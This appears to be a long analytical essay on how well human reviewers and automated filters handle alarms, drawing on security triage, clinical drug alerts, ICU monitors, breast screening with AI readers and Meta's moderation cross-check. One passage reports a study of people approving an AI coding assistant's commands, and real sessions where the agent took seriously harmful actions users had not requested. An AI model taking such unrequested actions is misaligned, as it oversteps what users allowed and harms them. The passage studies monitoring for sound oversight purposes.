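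According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people from missing rare targets, including forcing them to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. If adding a second searcher doesn't help, a filter that changes what the first searcher sees becomes more attractive.

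### Sorting security alarms

People in search experiments look at raw images, but a reviewer in a pipeline reads items that a detector has already flagged. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested a task closer to the reviewer's job. They recruited 52 volunteers, mainly through computing courses and mailing lists at a university, and asked them to act as junior security analysts. Each alarm concerned a user who had logged in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time available. The volunteers could consult a guide to innocent explanations, such as a private network that disguises the user's location, before they escalated or dismissed each alarm.

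Everyone judged 50 alarms. In one group 25 were real, and in the other only 7 were. After excluding one inattentive volunteer, the researchers compared the groups:

| | Half of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of real alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Mean share of real alarms escalated | 78% | 69% |
| Median precision of escalations | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for the task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

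Layman and Roden conclude that more false alarms reduced precision and speed but not sensitivity. The slower work is clear evidence that false alarms hurt performance. The drop in precision is less informative, because precision falls automatically when fewer of the alarms are real. The published averages imply that the group with fewer false alarms dismissed about 72% of them, and the group with more dismissed about 77%. At the first group's error rates, the second group's precision would have been only about 31%. The volunteers who saw more false alarms were therefore no worse at recognizing them.

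The finding on sensitivity is also weaker than it sounds. The medians are almost equal, but the mean fell by nine percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.10. One group had seven real alarms per person, so the experiment could easily have missed a real decline of that size. Both groups judged the same number of alarms in less than an hour, so the experiment varied the mix of alarms but not the length of the queue.

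Layman and Roden review earlier experiments that help explain when false alarms cause misses. People who know that an alarm is right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time tend to act on it about that often. But if they cannot check, they tend to obey every alarm or ignore every alarm. The volunteers had a guide to check against, and the students had a gauge. A reviewer who has only the warning might do much worse than either group.

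False alarms may also keep people from learning what a real danger looks like. In a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, one group trained on security alarms of which 52% were real, and another group trained on alarms of which 12% were real. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group that had trained with more real alarms caught more of the real ones in this set and escalated fewer false ones.

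### People approving commands

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent comparison of people with an automated monitor, a study of 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic, which sells the monitor, published the report when it made auto mode the default for many users of its programming assistant. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and the assistant occasionally asked permission to run a command. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

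Each of the 1,053 testers faced one planted dangerous command, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Given the sample size, the true refusal rate for such testers is between about 12% and 16%.

The monitor also blocked most of the commands that the testers refused, along with 800 that they approved. The testers refused only 6 commands that the monitor allowed, so having them review everything it let through would have caught 6 of its 116 misses.

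A permission request is a very imprecise alarm, and a user who approves it overrides the alarm. In these terms, the testers had the role of dismissing alarms, and they upheld fewer than one in seven of the real ones. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests. They evidently don't approve everything the assistant shows them, since they reject 39% of its plans, although people also reject plans as a matter of taste.

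Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. This difference is consistent with fatigue, though it may partly arise because the testers who answered the most requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, since even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have already been in the habit of approving requests, failed to recognize the danger, or not cared.

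The last possibility is the study's main weakness, because the testers were not working on their own code and a bad approval had no consequences for them. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the testers, these users had something to lose. But they had chosen their own settings, perhaps for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm, so the monitor may not account for the whole difference.

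The study also did not test whether people review requests more carefully when a filter removes some of them. To test this, Anthropic would have had to show some testers only the requests that the monitor flagged, then compare how many dangerous ones each group refused. The study did show that the monitor is much better than an inattentive person at deciding which requests to dismiss, although Anthropic's earlier tests found that it misses some real overeager actions. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

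### Assigned and sincere dissent

Experiments on devil's advocates mostly find that an assigned opponent improves decisions. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found, as De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize it, that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk explain in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that this research usually compares devil's advocacy with expert advice that nobody opposes. Unopposed advice is fairly easy to improve on, and an alarm followed by an ordinary investigation would probably improve on it too.

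*Uncovering hidden profiles* used a tougher comparison, pitting teams with a devil's advocate against teams that discussed freely. The teams worked on "hidden profile" problems, in which each member holds different facts and the best option becomes clear only when the team pools them. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit shrinks when the facts are more deeply hidden.

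Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, has argued for years that assigned dissent is a poor substitute for sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared the two. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and exchanged arguments with others, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups, a third argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter used the same words in both cases, so only the participant's belief about the dissenter's sincerity could make a difference. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

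*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes an earlier study in which a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their original view. The paper's own experiment compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group did not know, one known to agree with the assigned argument, and one known to disagree with it. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three. Even an advocate known to agree with the assigned argument was less effective than a sincere dissenter, so the assignment itself seems to weaken the effect.

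The findings are compatible because Schwenk mainly compared devil's advocates with no opposition, while Nemeth compared them with real opposition. An assigned advocate can be better than no opposition but worse than a colleague who actually disagrees.

This favors instructing the dismissal role to check the alarm rather than argue against it. A checker who investigates and concludes that the activity is harmless dissents sincerely, while one who must defend every flagged item is playing a part. A judge who knows the dissent is assigned may respond by thinking up more reasons to uphold the alarm. That would protect true alarms, but it would also make the judge less likely to accept the defense in the many cases where it is right.

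### From plans to warnings

In these studies the advocate usually argues against a plan, not a warning, and the benefit comes from making the group question a view it already holds. Whether a dismissal role does this depends on what the judge expects. If 19 alarms in 20 are false, an experienced judge probably assumes that the next one is false too, so a dismissal role argues for what the judge already believes, and the dissenter would be someone who argued that the alarm was real.

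The studies also score the quality of a decision or count good solutions, whereas a safety pipeline can make two kinds of error with very different consequences. A group could make better decisions on average while missing more dangers, and these scores would not show it. The time spent also differs, since groups in these experiments discuss a single problem, while Layman and Roden's volunteers spent 15 to 21 seconds on each alarm, which is hardly enough to read a counterargument, let alone reconsider.

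The closest test of assigned opposition on real alarm data used AI agents instead of people. Tsegai and colleagues built a system for security alarms in which a challenger agent argues against proposed dismissals as well as proposed escalations. The system missed 3.1% of attack alarms, compared with 40% for the best single agent on the same model. Because the challenger opposes whichever decision is proposed, as a traditional devil's advocate does, its success is little evidence about how an agent that argues only for dismissal would perform. The system also searched for missing evidence, which may account for much of the gain.

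### Implications for the two hypotheses

The second hypothesis needs reviewers to catch a larger share of real dangers in a short, precise queue than in a long, noisy one. The experiments give some idea of how much larger. Suppose a filter raised the share of real alarms in the queue to 50%, and reviewers behaved like the participants. By the break-even rule for fatigue, the filter would have to keep at least this share of true alarms to increase the number caught:

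| Experiment | Share real before the filter | Caught before | Caught at 50% | Retention needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 1% | 70% | 93% | 75% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 2% | 69% | 90% | 77% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 81% | 90% | 90% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 2% | 90% | 96% | 94% |
| Layman and Roden (means) | 14% | 69% | 78% | 88% |

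In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, the five single AI agents kept only about 30% to 60% of the true alarms and would fail in every row. The system with a challenger kept about 97% and would pass in every row. A filter is most useful where real alarms are very rare and reviewers can't take back a hasty answer. Where one alarm in ten is already real, a filter has to be very accurate to be worth having on these grounds alone.

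These thresholds are rough, because the differences behind the last two rows were not statistically significant and none of the participants did this work daily, as hospital doctors and security analysts do. Years of false alarms could do more damage than an hour. The time savings are better established. Layman and Roden's volunteers worked faster when fewer alarms were false, and a filter would also leave reviewers fewer alarms to read.

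The most relevant evidence for the first hypothesis concerns dangers that remain rare even after filtering. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarer items may also have been harder to recognize. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, thinks that players adjusted to how often each kind of item appeared. Even when a filter leaves a queue in which half the alarms are real, an unusual kind of attack can still account for only one alarm in a thousand. If the filter also tends to dismiss alarms about that kind of attack, the reviewer will see it even less often and be less prepared for it.

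## Clinical alerts: what happens when warnings are overridden or filtered

Doctors judge alarms every working day for patients in their care, while laboratory volunteers do it for about an hour. Hospital computers log each of the doctors' decisions. These logs cover millions of overrides but rarely record what happened to the patient afterwards.

### From prescription to override

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how allergy alerts work at a large teaching hospital in Alabama. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software compares the drug with the patient's recorded allergies. It raises an alert if the two are the same drug, if they belong to the same class (codeine for a patient allergic to morphine), or if a commercial database lists a possible cross-reaction. The alert halts the order, which the doctor can then cancel or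 let through by overriding the alert and picking a reason from a menu. Other alerts warn of harmful drug combinations, excessive doses, and drugs that are risky for older people or those with weak kidneys.

Hospitals call this kind of alert a soft stop. A hard stop blocks the order until the doctor takes a further step, usually phoning the pharmacy. A passive alert is a line of on-screen text that needs no response.

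When a doctor overrides an alert, the reason they give is a very short argument for dismissing it, and it is usually empty. Requiring a reason evidently does not make people explain themselves. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors selected no reason for 38% of them, and for another 43% the reason was "physician approved override", which only restates the decision. Doctors typed their own explanation 13,461 times, and about two thirds of these entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

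### Override rates and what they measure

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers who checked the overrides afterwards judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. The ranges are also wide within single types of alert:

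| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Risk in old age | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

Some of the variation comes from the alerts themselves. In 2015 Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own prescribing software, whose kidney alerts the staff had carefully tailored, with a commercial product. Two of the reviewed studies cover its intensive care units before and after the change. Doctors overrode 74% of kidney alerts in the old system and 97% in the new one, and the share of these overrides that reviewers judged appropriate rose from 27% to 88%. This doesn't necessarily mean that doctors became better at judging kidney alerts. About half of the kidney overrides in the later study were of warnings about electrolytes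 such as potassium. The old system had no active alerts for these, and most of the warnings were trivial. A high rate of appropriate overrides can therefore be a sign that a system raises too many unnecessary alerts.

The mix of drugs also matters. Reviewers judged only 44% of dose overrides appropriate in the later Boston study, where three quarters of them concerned benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives. In another intensive care study, described in PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides*, the figure was almost 90%, and the most common drug was insulin. (PSNet is AHRQ's patient-safety website.)

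Researchers count overrides differently. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, studied passive alerts in a Seoul emergency department. Their earlier study there counted an override whenever the computer log showed an unchanged order, and found a rate of 62%. For the 2022 study, they read patients' records and found that doctors often deleted an order after an alert, then re-entered it within 48 hours. Counting these cases as overrides gave a rate of 93%. Part of the increase may have come from changes to the hospital's alert database and from the researchers' choice of alert types that doctors often overrode.

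Studies define an "appropriate" alert differently. Alsaidan and colleagues called an alert appropriate if it followed its own rules, and 80% of 307 sampled alerts met that standard. Park and colleagues required an alert to be relevant to the particular patient, and only 28 of 382 (7%) were. In most of the reviewed studies, the people judging the overrides agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied the same written criteria.

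The share of overrides that were appropriate, even when accurate, does not measure how many true alarms were retained. In the Seoul sample, doctors overrode 355 alerts, and 340 of those overrides (96%) were justified. But they heeded only 13 of the 28 relevant alerts and wrongly overrode the other 15, so true-alarm retention was 46% (95% confidence interval about 30% to 64%). Tsegai and colleagues' AI agents showed the same pattern with security alarms.

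### Allergy alerts that keep coming back

In 2023 the Alabama hospital's software raised 101,492 allergy alerts about 9,111 patients, an average of 11 each. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them. The prescribed drug was the one on the patient's allergy list in only 9.7% of cases, and the rest were matches by class or possible cross-reaction.

Such broad matching is one of two main causes of false allergy alerts that Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018) discuss in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. The other is the allergy list, which often mixes true allergies with side effects such as nausea. Errors on the list are hard to remove. In one study they cite, 55 patients whose skin tests had been negative for penicillin allergy returned to the hospital within a year, and staff recorded the allergy again for 20 of them.

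For 70% of the Alabama alerts, the patient had received the drug before, and for 52%, the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy. The researchers suggest that the hospital might safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts, because these patients presumably tolerate the drug. Like the best AI filters for software alarms, such a filter would rely on evidence that the detector does not use.

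However, this evidence shows only that the patient received the drug, not that nothing went wrong. Many patients will have received it because a doctor overrode an earlier alert. If the doctor did so out of habit, a filter based on past prescriptions would automatically suppress later alerts for the same drug.

The researchers raise the possibility that doctors override alerts out of habit, and their figures are consistent with this. Doctors overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of this. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. If doctors had been weighing each alert, the override rates would probably have differed more between these groups.

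### Overload or desensitisation

Researchers use "alert fatigue" for two processes. In *overload*, clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort, so they miss what matters. In *desensitisation*, they respond less to an alert each time they see it. A filter that removes uninformative alerts should help with overload, but a hospital might do better to redesign or retire old alerts if the problem is desensitisation.

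In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both accounts on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records included about 1.3 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine) and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. If overload is the cause, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they see more patients, treat sicker patients, or receive more alerts per visit or more repeated alerts. If desensitisation is the cause, they should respond well to a new reminder at first and then gradually stop.

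The number of patients and visits clinicians had did not affect how likely they were to accept a reminder. For each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood that a clinician accepted any one of them was 30% lower. It was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These results suggest that clinicians were overloaded by the alerts rather than by the amount of work.

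If the 30% figure reflects cause and effect, sending more reminders can lead clinicians to accept fewer of them. Suppose a clinician receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. A fourth reminder would lower the acceptance rate to 14%, or 0.56 per visit. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit, so filtering out the least useful one might not reduce the number accepted, which is the effect the second hypothesis depends on.

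But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, not the same clinician with more and fewer alerts. One result also counts against overload as the explanation, since clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Nor does accepting a reminder show that the clinician was right, and a clinician may refuse a repeated reminder because they considered it carefully the first time.

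The study provides the least evidence about the alerts that are most dangerous to ignore. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so the rate had little room to fall, whatever the cause. The study also does not rule out desensitisation, because six reminders are a small test of it. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

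### Injuries after overrides

Only 5 of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked for injuries caused by drugs, and all five reported more of them after inappropriate overrides. The later Boston study covered 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units between July 2016 and April 2017. Two pharmacists judged 81.6% of them appropriate. The patient received the drug in 1,636 cases. Other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' judgments, found 56 definite or possible injuries.

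There were 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, a sixfold difference. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with an extra 2.25 days in intensive care. This is good evidence that the pharmacists could identify the riskier overrides. But if the rates refer to cases where the patient received the drug, only about 13 of the 56 injuries followed inappropriate overrides. The other 43 or so followed appropriate ones, which were far more common. A drug can be the right choice and still do harm, so doctors who never overrode an alert inappropriately would still have seen most of these injuries.

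The reviewers classed only four of the injuries as definite. In 36 cases the injury was a prolonged QT interval, a change in the heart's electrical activity that raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but may never be noticed by the patient. One patient, whose QT interval was already long on admission, had a cardiac arrest after a doctor overrode an interaction alert, and died a few days later. The reviewers considered a link to the override possible.

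Other studies suggest that serious harm is uncommon. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises a review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care, in which researchers identified seven adverse drug events. These events were more likely when the override was a mistake. Légat and colleagues found only one study of allergy alerts that reported what happened to patients, and injuries after overrides were also infrequent in that study.

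Hospital records probably miss some of the harm. The Boston researchers followed patients only until they left hospital, and note that muscle damage from one of the common interactions usually takes longer to develop than an intensive care stay. Someone also has to notice an injury, write it down and suspect the drug, which is hard when, for example, delirium caused by a sedative looks much like delirium caused by critical illness.

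The records cannot show that an override caused an injury. Doctors may wrongly override more alerts when a patient is very ill and everyone is in a hurry, and such patients come to harm more often anyway. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and a score of organ failure, but these may not fully account for the severity of illness or the time pressure. A study of overrides also leaves out patients whose doctors followed an alert they should have overridden. To find those patients, researchers have to make an alert hard to dismiss and observe the results.

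### A warning that doctors could hardly dismiss

Brian Strom and colleagues ran a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals and published it in 2010. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe it in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. The trial concerned prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept doing so.

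The team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to continue with the phone calls or to receive a near-hard stop, a window with the message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A clinician could bypass it by phoning the pharmacy, or by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, which happened only seven times. Both groups received some warning, so the trial tested how easy a warning should be to dismiss, not whether to give one.

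The new alert made clinicians less likely to reorder the drug. After 57% of the 194 alerts, they did not reorder it within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the other group when the alert would have appeared. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined. Clinicians may have become desensitised to the alert or learned to bypass it.

The ethics board was at first so confident the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from half the clinicians was acceptable. After about six months, it stopped the trial to protect the patients of clinicians who were receiving the alert. One patient had waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient had not received it as a preventive treatment. Two others had gone without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot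 in these patients' records that the delays could have caused.

At the comparison group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders anyway. They dropped 111, so the alert changed about 85 decisions, or 21 for every delayed treatment. Whether the benefit justified the delays depends on how many of those 85 orders would have led to bleeding. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, and that finding out would require a further review of the records of patients who received both drugs. Several alerts often concerned the same patient, so fewer than 85 people were protected.

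In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom recommends using hard stops "extremely judiciously", in situations where there is no alternative, such as when a pregnant woman is prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. There is almost never a good reason for that prescription. The prescriptions that triggered the warfarin alert could be appropriate for several reasons, but the people who knew those reasons could not easily use them.

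### Filters for heart alarms

Monitors in intensive care units sound so often that designers have tried to make them filter out false alarms automatically. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, cite studies in which up to 86% of alarms were false and only 2% to 9% were important for managing the patient. They organised a public competition, the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, to find software that could suppress false alarms while keeping the real ones.

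The organisers collected 1,250 alarms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe. Each warned of one of five life-threatening heart rhythms, and experts had labelled it true or false. Competitors developed their software on 750 of the alarms, and the organisers scored it on the other 500, which they kept secret.

A simple sample program checked heart alarms against the patient's blood pressure signal. A loose electrode can make a healthy heart seem to have stopped, but it does not affect a blood pressure sensor. The program worked out the heart rate from the blood pressure signal and silenced the alarm if the signal was clean and the heart rate contradicted the alarm. Theory favours this kind of dismissal because it rests on separate evidence.

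The score was

score = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

where TP is the number of true alarms kept, TN the number of false alarms silenced, FP the number of false alarms kept, and FN the number of true alarms silenced. Multiplying FN by five made silencing a true alarm the worst mistake. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best entry scored 81.39 using only the data available when the alarm sounded. In a second event, which allowed up to 30 seconds of later data, the best entry scored 85.04. Waiting probably helped, but different teams won the two events, so the extra data may not explain the whole difference.

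These scores do not show how many real alarms the software silenced. Suppose 40 of 100 alarms are real. Keeping all 100 scores 40, and silencing all 100 scores 23. A program could score 81 by keeping every real alarm and silencing 41 of the 60 false ones, or by silencing all 60 false alarms along with four or five real ones, about 11% of the real alarms.

The fivefold penalty is also milder than it looks, because near a score of 81, silencing one more real alarm lowers a program's score about as much as keeping 4.2 more false ones. A program built to maximise its score would therefore silence any alarm with less than about a 19% chance of being real. In decision theory, that threshold makes sense only if missing a life-threatening rhythm is about four times as bad as a needless alarm. A hospital would presumably set the ratio much higher, so a winning entry would need a stricter threshold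 for silencing alarms before anyone used it on a ward.

The competition tested software on recordings, so it could not show whether nurses respond faster when fewer alarms sound. The organisers also included at most three alarms of each type from any patient, at least five minutes apart, so that programs would not rely on the patient's earlier alarms. A program that did could carry a wrong classification over to the next alarm.

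### Panels that clear mammograms

Breast screening gives an unusually complete record of what a dismissal role misses. Women whose mammograms a panel has cleared are invited back for another screening, and in Norway a national registry also records the cancers that doctors find between screenings.

In Norway's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently and score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If either gives a score of 2 or more, the two discuss the case, bringing in a third if they cannot agree, and either recall the woman for more tests or dismiss the alarm. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women screened between 2006 and 2017. After these discussions, the radiologists recalled 19,780 women, 3,024 of whom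 had cancer, and dismissed the alarm for 30,242.

Of the dismissed women, 117 were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening, and 277 were diagnosed at that screening two years later. Together they are 1.3% of the dismissed cases, a slight undercount because some women did not return for the next screening. Compared with women whom neither radiologist had flagged, dismissed women had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer between screenings and 2.8 times the odds of one at the next screening.

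Some of the tumours may have been invisible or may not have existed yet, so the panels did not necessarily make 394 mistakes. Women whom the panels recalled, and in whom thorough further tests found no cancer, also had raised odds of a later cancer, 1.8 times between screenings and 1.7 times at the next one. Some of the excess among dismissed women therefore probably reflects a higher underlying risk. But the gap between 2.8 and 1.7 is too large to be chance, so the panels very likely dismissed some cancers that more tests would have found.

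If all 394 cancers were detectable when the panels met, true-alarm retention was 88%, and the panels spared 76 women a needless recall for each cancer they dismissed. If only the 117 found between screenings were detectable, retention was 96%, and the panels spared about 257 women for each. Fan and colleagues estimated that finding a cancer in European screening is worth 111 needless recalls, which lies between the two ratios. Even with data from nearly half a million women and a national registry, whether the panels' dismissals were worthwhile therefore depends on how many of the later cancers they could have caught.

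A more favourable study, led by Nuala Healy and reported in AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*, found that consensus review reduced recalls without affecting cancer detection. Dismissal rates also vary between panels. The Norwegian panels dismissed 75% of cases that only one radiologist had flagged. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024), an audit of a British unit, found that its panel dismissed 62%.

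Recent studies have examined what arbitration panels do when one of the two readers is an AI system. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old mammograms from 45,602 women in London. The researchers replaced the second radiologist's verdict with a Google system's and asked 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, to settle the cases that needed arbitration. They knew which women had developed cancer over the following 39 months, so they could count the cancers flagged before arbitration and those still flagged after it.

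| When doctors found the cancer | Flagged by a reader or the AI | Still flagged after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 99% | 92% |
| Before the next screening | 32% | 9% |
| At the next screening | 34% | 8% |

As intended, arbitration raised the share of healthy women correctly cleared, from 88.2% to 96.8%. It kept most of the cancers that human readers had originally found but dismissed about three quarters of the flagged cancers they had originally missed. In total, the panels overruled 93 correct alarms from the AI. The losses were concentrated among the cancers that are hardest for people to see, which resembles the repeated failure in the first hypothesis.

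Some of these dismissals were reasonable. For 84 of the 93 women, the researchers knew where the cancer was. In 36 cases the AI had marked only the wrong places, so the panel was right to reject the evidence it saw, even though the woman had cancer. In 24 cases the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else. The panels could also consult earlier mammograms for most of the 93 women, and often said that these had changed their decision. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with the same system at five British screening services. The system flagged 25% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, but located the exact tumour in only 58% of those cases.

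The dismissals eliminated most of the gain from the more sensitive detector. Before arbitration, a human reader and the AI together flagged 65% of the cancers, compared with 56% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 49% and 48%. The AI still saved a good deal of work, because the screening service needed 46% fewer initial readings, although arbitrations rose by 53%.

Panels may also hold an AI's alarms to a higher standard than a colleague's. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that in a trial of nearly 55,000 women, panels recalled 14.2% of the women flagged only by a radiologist but 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that the recalls begun by the AI were 85% more likely to reveal a cancer than those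 begun by a radiologist. The panels seem to have upheld only the AI's most convincing alarms, in which case some of the weaker ones they dismissed were probably real too.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* found no such gap in precision. An AI system sent 1,345 additional mammograms to senior readers, who recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, a precision of 20%, close to the centre's usual 21.9%. The readers dismissed most of the alarms quickly, more than half of them after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms. Only follow-up like Norway's can show how many of the other 1,290 women had a cancer that more tests would have found.

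## Content moderation: second opinions and appeals

On a social media platform, an alarm is a finding by software, a reviewer or another user that a post may break the rules. Platforms reconsider alarms both before and after acting on them, whereas breast screening panels settle disputed alarms before anyone acts. Dismissing an alarm prevents a mistaken removal if the alarm was false, but leaves a harmful post up if it was true. In breast screening, follow-up later reveals some of the cancers that panels dismissed, but platforms have no comparable way of detecting the harmful posts they left up.

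| Procedure | Who starts it | The post meanwhile | Error it can correct | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second review before removal | The platform | Usually visible | Mistaken removal | Harmful post left up |
| Appeal against a removal | The person who posted | Removed | Mistaken removal | Harmful post restored |
| Appeal against leaving a post up | The person who reported it | Visible | Harmful post left up | Mistaken removal |

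A second review before removal is a form of binding dismissal. It does some harm even if the reviewers never make a mistake, because people keep seeing a harmful post until the review is finished. If posts are instead removed first and reviewed on appeal, the delay harms people whose harmless posts were removed, because those posts stay down until the appeal succeeds.

Platforms can also recheck their own removals without waiting for an appeal. Meta does this through its High Impact False Positive Override system. A case record in CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, contrasts it with Meta's General Secondary Review, which looks for mistakes before the company acts.

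### How cross-check worked

General Secondary Review is the newer of the two parts of cross-check, a Meta system that dates from 2013. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (2022) describes how both parts worked that year. The board is a body of outside experts that Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions.

The older part used lists of accounts whose posts always received extra review. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, about 660,000 users and entities such as pages were on these lists in October 2021. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add a name. By 2022 the lists included governments and officials, people involved in major world events, media organisations and businesses, accounts that Meta had often penalised by mistake, and accounts where a mistake could cause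 legal trouble. A business could qualify by spending enough on Meta's platforms or bringing in enough revenue. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake.

When software or a reviewer found that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, Meta usually removed it at once. A post from a listed account stayed up and went to a regional "Market Team" of employees and contractors who knew the local language and context. The review ended if they found no violation; otherwise, the post stayed up while an "Early Response Team" looked at it.

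This second team could order the removal or keep the post under exceptions that most reviewers cannot apply, such as newsworthiness. But it had no regional or language expertise and relied on the Market Team's translations. Difficult cases could go on to policy, legal and communications staff, and then to Meta's global leadership. A post could go through five reviews, counting the first finding, and people could view, like and share it throughout.

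General Secondary Review, which Meta extended to all users in early 2022, ranked posts instead of relying on lists alone. Software scored each post that Meta was about to act against, based on the chance of a mistake, the post's likely reach, the sensitivity of the topic, the severity of the penalty and the identity of the account. High-scoring posts waited for one more review, which was usually final. Reviewers had to handle posts from the listed accounts first. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, Meta carried out its original decision.

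Removing a listed account's post required agreement at every stage, so one reviewer who found no violation could end the process. Suppose two reviewers check each post after the first finding, and each independently gets 10% of posts wrong. They would remove only 1% of the harmless posts that reached them, but they would leave up 19% of the harmful ones. Another Meta system, Dynamic Multi Review, sends a post to several reviewers and follows the majority. With three reviewers of the same quality, a majority would get 2.8% of posts wrong in each direction. In practice, the reviewers' errors would overlap, especially where the Early Response Team depended on the Market Team's translation.

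When reviewers fell behind, harmful posts from the listed accounts stayed visible for longer, while Meta removed posts awaiting General Secondary Review that a reviewer might have cleared. Many of those removals were probably mistakes, since reviewers cleared 70% to 80% of the ranked posts they did reach.

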